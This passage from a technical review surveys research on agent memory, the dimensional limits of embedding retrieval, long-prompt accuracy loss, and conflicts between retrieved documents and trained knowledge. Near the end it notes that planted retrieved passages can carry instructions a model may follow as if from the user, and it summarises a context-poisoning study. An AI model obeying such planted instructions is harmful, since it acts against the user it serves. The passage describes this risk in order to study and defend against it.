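Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which cost more than three times as much as the full history and achieved less than half the gain. But Mem0 matched the full history's gain at the same cost, although its total score was somewhat lower. The series also contained only tens of problems, whereas an agent that works for a year will produce far more history than fits in a prompt and will need some way to select from it.

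The researchers also measured an agent's gain on the first problem after a change, which shows how well earlier lessons carry over, separately from its gain on the problems that followed, which shows how quickly it adapts. Sonnet with its own notes gained the most on the first problem but adapted less well. ACE gained almost nothing on the first problem, so most of its improvement came from repeated practice under the same conditions. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback. None of the systems updated the model's weights, so the benchmark doesn't show whether training would have done better.

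*SCLATE* (2026) reports more favourable results for memory in general. Over 346 rounds of work with ten models, every memory setup beat the same agent software without memory. But in 11 of 50 comparisons, adding a separate memory system gave a lower score than the software's built-in notes alone. A developer should therefore compare a new memory system with the notes the agent already keeps, as well as with an agent that has no memory.

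An agent that does better with memory than without it may not be using what it learned from earlier tasks. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested this with research agents working on a series of energy-system tasks. Before each task, an agent received its summaries of earlier tasks in the series, summaries from an unrelated series, or no summaries. For Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, the unrelated summaries led to about the same final improvement as the relevant ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the relevant summaries led to worse final results than the unrelated ones. The useful part of the summaries may have been general advice about running experiments, which a developer could write once and give to every agent. The test covered only one series, but the control is easy enough to include in any evaluation of memory.

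The choice of tasks also affects the result, because an agent can't benefit much from past attempts that have nothing in common with its next task. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built series in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and compared them with ordinary series that offer no such guarantee. The ordinary series hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. On those series and on held-out tasks, memory often gave little benefit and sometimes made agents worse.

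### Keeping memory useful

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes four points where memory can fail. The system may not preserve a lesson, the agent may not find it, the agent may find it but not use it, or using it may not improve the result. Each failure needs a different remedy. Better search, for example, won't help an agent that doesn't use the notes it finds.

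Some lessons do harm because the agent applies them to the wrong kind of task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, tested this on code repair, where the same families of bugs kept returning. They checked each proposed lesson by running tests, then stored it with the bug family it came from. Restricting retrieval to lessons from the same family raised the average score from 0.713 to 0.816, although the agent had learned the same lessons. In a larger set of 27 runs, this method beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055 and one with a single shared memory by 0.063, so sharing one memory was slightly worse than never updating it.

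Lessons from past attempts can carry over well to new tasks that are similar enough. *MUSE*'s memory system raised the share of correct programs on 140 scientific coding tasks from 44.3% to 62.1% using only lessons from a different benchmark. Lessons from attempts on the target benchmark itself raised the share to 66.4%, so most of the gain was possible without earlier attempts on that benchmark.

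A lesson can also be wrong from the start, because an agent may succeed without understanding why. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), the software that writes the notes checks them against the environment first. The analyst's agent could similarly query the orders table before recording that status 4 means cancelled. In one database task, an agent without memory ran seven queries and failed. It succeeded in nine queries with notes drawn only from past attempts, and in two with a note that included a checked link between tables.

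Across 90 office tasks, memory reduced the average number of calls from 30–72 to 14–28, depending on the setting. The reported costs exclude writing and checking the notes, so a company would save money only if its agents reused the notes often enough.

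## When does access to outside information fail to help?

An agent with a good search tool and a large collection of notes can still answer wrongly. The collection may lack the fact, or the search may miss it. Even if the search finds it, the model may overlook it in a long prompt, reject it, or rely on a false passage instead. Fixing one of these failures often doesn't fix another.

### When the collection lacks the answer

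Retrieval doesn't help when the collection lacks the needed information, for example because nobody wrote it down. In the household experiments, the untrained agent rarely completed hard tasks when its collection covered only easy ones. Fine-tuning on the same collection wouldn't supply the missing information either, so someone has to add it or give the agent a tool that can obtain it.

When retrieved text lacks information needed to answer a question, the model should ideally decline to answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tested whether models do. They call retrieved text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a plausible answer. For a question about first-quarter revenue, a memo that defines revenue but omits the start of the fiscal year is relevant but insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 answered well from sufficient text, but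 often gave wrong answers from insufficient text when they should have declined. Gemma, a smaller model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text, apparently because passages on the right subject made it more willing to guess.

The researchers then used a sufficiency rating and the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

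Newer models guess less, at least when answering from memory. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) looked at the questions each model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer to 92% of them instead of declining, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra. This is only indirect evidence about retrieval, because a model that declines to answer from memory may still guess when given an incomplete document.

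Retrieval-aware fine-tuning can make missing information more harmful. The ScienceWorld agent was trained with relevant records in every prompt, and when the collection was empty, it did worse than an agent trained without retrieval.

### What the number of dimensions limits

Even if the collection contains the answer, the search has to rank it near the top. An embedding search gives each document one vector, and the number of dimensions in that vector limits which rankings are possible.

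Suppose the vectors have one dimension, and three documents are at 1, 2 and 3. The query is a number, q, so the dot products are q, 2q and 3q. The document at 3 ranks first if q is positive, the document at 1 ranks first if q is negative, and all three tie if q is zero. The document at 2 can never rank first on its own, no matter how good the network that produces q is.

Adding a second dimension fixes this. If a document at position t has the vector (t, t²), the three vectors are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The query (4, −1) then gives scores of 3, 4 and 3, so the middle document ranks first.

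Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a search needs if users might want any set of k documents out of n. They assume that every vector has length one. For each set, some query must also score every wanted document at least 2γ above every unwanted one. This gap protects the ranking from small errors, such as those caused by rounding. Writing C(n, k) for the number of possible sets, they prove that the number of dimensions d must satisfy

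d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

The proof takes two different sets, S and T, with queries u_S and u_T. Some document i is in S but not T, and some document j is in T but not S. The query u_S scores i at least 2γ above j, while u_T scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two inequalities gives

(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ,

where v_i and v_j are the document vectors. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions is proportional to the radius to the power d, which leaves room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ balls. Each possible set needs its own ball, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

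The bound is small for ordinary questions. With γ = 0.1, retrieving any pair from 100 documents requires at least log 4,950 / log 11 ≈ 3.5 dimensions, which rounds up to four. Retrieving any ten from a million documents requires at least 52. The bound exceeds 4,096, about the largest number of dimensions used in research, only for very large sets, such as any 1,000 of 10 million documents.

Weller and colleagues then adjusted the vectors directly, with no text involved, until every pair was retrievable. For 100 documents this took about 18 dimensions instead of four. They extrapolated from small cases like this one and estimated that 4,096 dimensions would stop being enough at about 250 million documents.

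Later work suggests that this test measured the difficulty of finding good vectors more than a limit of geometry. If tiny gaps between scores are acceptable, the required dimension depends only on k, as Wang, Yin and colleagues proved in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*. Extending the earlier trick shows why. Let the document at position t have the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve the documents at a and b, choose the query whose scores equal

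−(t − a)²(t − b)²

plus a constant. This expression is zero at a and b and negative everywhere else, so those two documents rank first in a collection of any size. But the next document may score almost as high, so a small error could change the result.

Larger gaps don't require many dimensions either. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that the dimension needed for the best achievable gap grows only in proportion to k log(n/k). They also found that training with the sigmoid loss succeeded with far fewer dimensions than training with InfoNCE, the objective Weller and colleagues used in their direct test.

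### A simple search that embedding models fail

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries is a question about who likes a particular thing. Each query has two correct documents, always from the same set of 46, and the queries cover almost all of the 1,035 possible pairs.

Embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into the first 100 results, although the task looks trivial. When they had only the 46 documents to search, their first 20 results still left out some of the right ones. The models had 1,024 or more dimensions, whereas directly adjusted vectors had handled the same 46 documents with 12.

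Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the problem to the query vectors. They kept the document vectors that existing models had produced and used the right answers to calculate the best query vector for each question. These query vectors retrieved every right document on LIMIT and about 98% on BRIGHT, a set of harder questions whose right documents often share few words with the question. The next table shows what real search methods retrieved. If a question has two right documents, the score is the percentage of them in the first two results. BRIGHT scores are averages over its 12 subjects.

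| Search method | LIMIT | LIMIT, fine-tuned | BRIGHT | BRIGHT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 91.7 | – | 9.2 | – |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B (one vector per text) | 1.5 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | 52.5 | 99.8 | 7.5 | 17.6 |

After fine-tuning, the single-vector model Qwen3 got every LIMIT training query right but failed on new ones, even though their answers came from the same 46 documents. Wikum and colleagues caution that a better training method might work. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) tested one designed to make better use of the available dimensions, but the resulting model found under 4% of the correct LIMIT documents in its first 100 results, slightly less than ordinary embedding models did.

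Wikum and colleagues also proved that a good query encoder can exist and still be hard to learn. In their artificial task, changing one word of a query can make an entirely different set of documents correct. A small network could produce perfect query vectors, but a learner that uses only averages over the training data, which is roughly how gradient descent works, would need an exponential number of steps to beat chance. An algorithm that uses individual examples solves the same task quickly, so the proof doesn't apply to every way of learning. It also doesn't show that real searches are this hard.

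### What the alternatives cost

GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token and compares them when a query arrives, a method called *late interaction*. With query vectors q_i and document vectors d_j, its score is

score(q, d) = Σ_i max_j (q_i · d_j).

With multiple vectors, each query token counts only its best match. If the query is about who likes quokkas, one matching token can identify the right person, whereas a single vector has to combine that person's dozens of interests. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) that for some families of documents and queries, single vectors need exponential size to rank correctly, while multiple vectors need only polynomial size.

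The main drawback of late interaction is storage. *Spectral Retrieval* (2026) estimates that, for 200-token documents, an index with one vector per token is about 200 times the size of a single-vector index, or about 20 times after compression. Late interaction also did worse than the fine-tuned Qwen3 model on BRIGHT, so it doesn't solve searches that require reasoning.

BM25 avoids the limit because it in effect gives every word its own dimension, but it needs the query and the document to share words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3's fell by 38.9%. *Learned sparse* search also keeps one dimension per word, but trains a network to choose the words and their weights. One such model, *Milco* (2025), found 73.5% of LIMIT's relevant documents in its first 100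 results.

A language model can also read the candidate documents itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when they were in one prompt with all 46 documents. Doing this with 50,000 documents would be expensive, and reranking a shortlist can't recover a document that the first search missed. For questions like those in BRIGHT, an agent that reads results and searches again seems more promising than any single search.

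Moving the documents into weights doesn't avoid the problem if a search still has to choose the LoRA module. Back and colleagues tried three ways of choosing modules by comparing them with the question's tokens, and none consistently performed as well as perfect selection. Using a single module for the whole collection avoids the search, but it lost much of the accuracy in the earlier tests.

### Does length itself do harm?

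A model may fail to use the right passage even when it is in the prompt. Early tests showed that models used information less accurately when it was in the middle of a long prompt than at the beginning or end. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports that this "lost in the middle" effect appeared in models with context windows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

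In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can find information in a long prompt can also use it. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and unrelated essays in between. In a separate test, they asked each model to copy out the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B copied both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 exam problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

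Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces, and even when they hid the extra tokens from the model's attention. They concluded that length alone lowers accuracy. But blank spaces affected larger models inconsistently. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points, while Gemini gained 6 to 9.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes the conclusion. In five small models, the share of attention that stayed on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in accuracy loss, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. One 1.5-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy when 32,000 tokens of neutral text were added. Hiding the same text from its attention lowered its accuracy by 46 points, so masking can itself reduce accuracy and isn't a clean test of length. These were retrieval tasks, though, and the models Du and colleagues tested could also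 still copy the evidence, so length may do little harm to finding a fact and more to reasoning with it.

The earlier softmax example shows how a similar passage competes for attention. A token that scored 8 received about 75% of the weight when a thousand others scored 0. Because e⁸ is about 2,981, adding another token that scores 8 reduces the first token's share to

2,981 / (2 × 2,981 + 1,000) ≈ 43%.

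About 3,000 more neutral tokens would have the same effect, so last year's version of the finance memo can do more harm than many pages about something else. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), the harm from irrelevant text likewise depended on its content, not its position, and stopped growing at about 50 tokens.

Training on longer inputs helps a model handle some irrelevant text, but in one test it hardly helped when that text looked like evidence. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) added 800 tokens of irrelevant text to the evidence given to a small classification model. When the added text was encyclopedia sentences, accuracy was 57% for the original model and 80% for a version trained on longer inputs. When it resembled the model's normal inputs, accuracy was 42% and 44%.

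Other fixes have had some success. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o recite the relevant evidence and then answer from a new, shorter prompt, which improved its results on a long-text benchmark by up to 4%. Ram and colleagues built sharper attention into their models, which gave relative gains of 17% to 82% on long-text tasks. Better search can also keep similar but wrong passages out of the prompt.

### How current models handle long prompts

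Frontier models have improved quickly at finding one passage among similar ones. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must return the reply to one of them, such as the third poem on a subject. The blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on prompts of 512,000 to a million tokens. For that same range, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on shorter prompts.

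Following a chain of facts through a long prompt is harder. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave models descriptions of recent scientific papers and asked whether citations connected one paper to another. The prompts contained about 200,000 tokens, including unrelated text. Some questions were multiple choice, and others asked how many papers were reachable from a starting point. The table gives overall accuracy by the number of papers on the path.

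| Model | Shorter path | 32 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83–87% (4 to 16 papers) | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% (8 papers) | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% (4 papers) | 52% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% (4 papers) | 41% |

Prompt length mattered less than the number of steps. When the prompt grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, which could be due to chance, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna showed no clear change. The kind of unrelated text made no clear difference either.

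The weaker models seem to have stopped searching too early. On multiple-choice questions that always included a right answer, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68%. When the option "none of these" was added, which was never correct, Luna's score fell to 14% and it wrote about half as much before answering. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. A stronger model can therefore avoid this failure, but having the same model reason more was a less reliable fix. More reasoning raised Luna's overall accuracy from 38% to 48%, but it used eight times as many output tokens and did not consistently help two other models. A tool might work better, since a short program can follow every citation exactly, but Tran and Saparov did not test this.

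Average accuracy can also hide harm from irrelevant text, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added meaningless text to exam questions and found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 changed some of their answers, though average accuracy didn't reveal this. A company that needs consistent answers should compare them question by question.

### When a document contradicts the model

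A model may retrieve the right passage and still answer from what it learned in training. For example, if a company's fiscal year starts on an unusual date, the model might treat the date as a mistake.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured such conflicts in *ClashEval* by altering the answers in documents on topics including drug doses and sports records. When a model answered correctly without the document but the document gave a wrong answer, the model adopted the wrong answer more than 60% of the time. It was more likely to keep its own answer when the document's answer was less plausible or when its initial confidence was higher.

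These tendencies protect a model from absurd errors, but they also make it less likely to accept surprising facts. Training the model to trust documents more would help it accept those facts, but it would also let in more absurd errors. Developers need training examples in which the document is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and a clue such as its date or source indicates which. Better search can also help by finding a second document that confirms an unusual rule.

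Updating the weights can remove the conflict by changing the stored belief, as Back and colleagues did with their altered facts, but many such changes would probably also damage the model's knowledge of similar facts. For a single fiscal-year rule, it is easier to state in the prompt that the company's rule overrides the usual convention.

### When the source is wrong

Search ranks passages by relevance, not by whether they are true. A false passage that uses the words of a likely question may rank above a correct one, so better search alone can't fix this failure. The writer may have made an honest mistake or planted the passage to mislead the model. A planted passage can also contain instructions, which a model may follow as if they came from the user.

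*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested how false alternatives affect accuracy when the right evidence is also in the prompt. Accuracy fell when the other records had the same format as the correct one and contained plausible wrong answers. Records with similar names had little effect on the stronger models. The evidence is limited because 35% of the calls to Claude Sonnet 4 failed and were excluded from the analysis. The records also were not written to deceive a particular system, so a deliberate attack could do more damage.

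Stronger models with tools can often cope with outdated text. In most of the simulated company tasks described earlier, an outdated version of a needed fact was still on file. With access to files and a command line, Claude Opus 5.5 would have answered about 82% of those tasks correctly even if all its errors had occurred on them. However, some of the outdated facts may never have reached its prompt.

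Fine-tuning does not protect against false documents, because the model learns their false statements along with everything else. It may then repeat those statements without a source the analyst could check.
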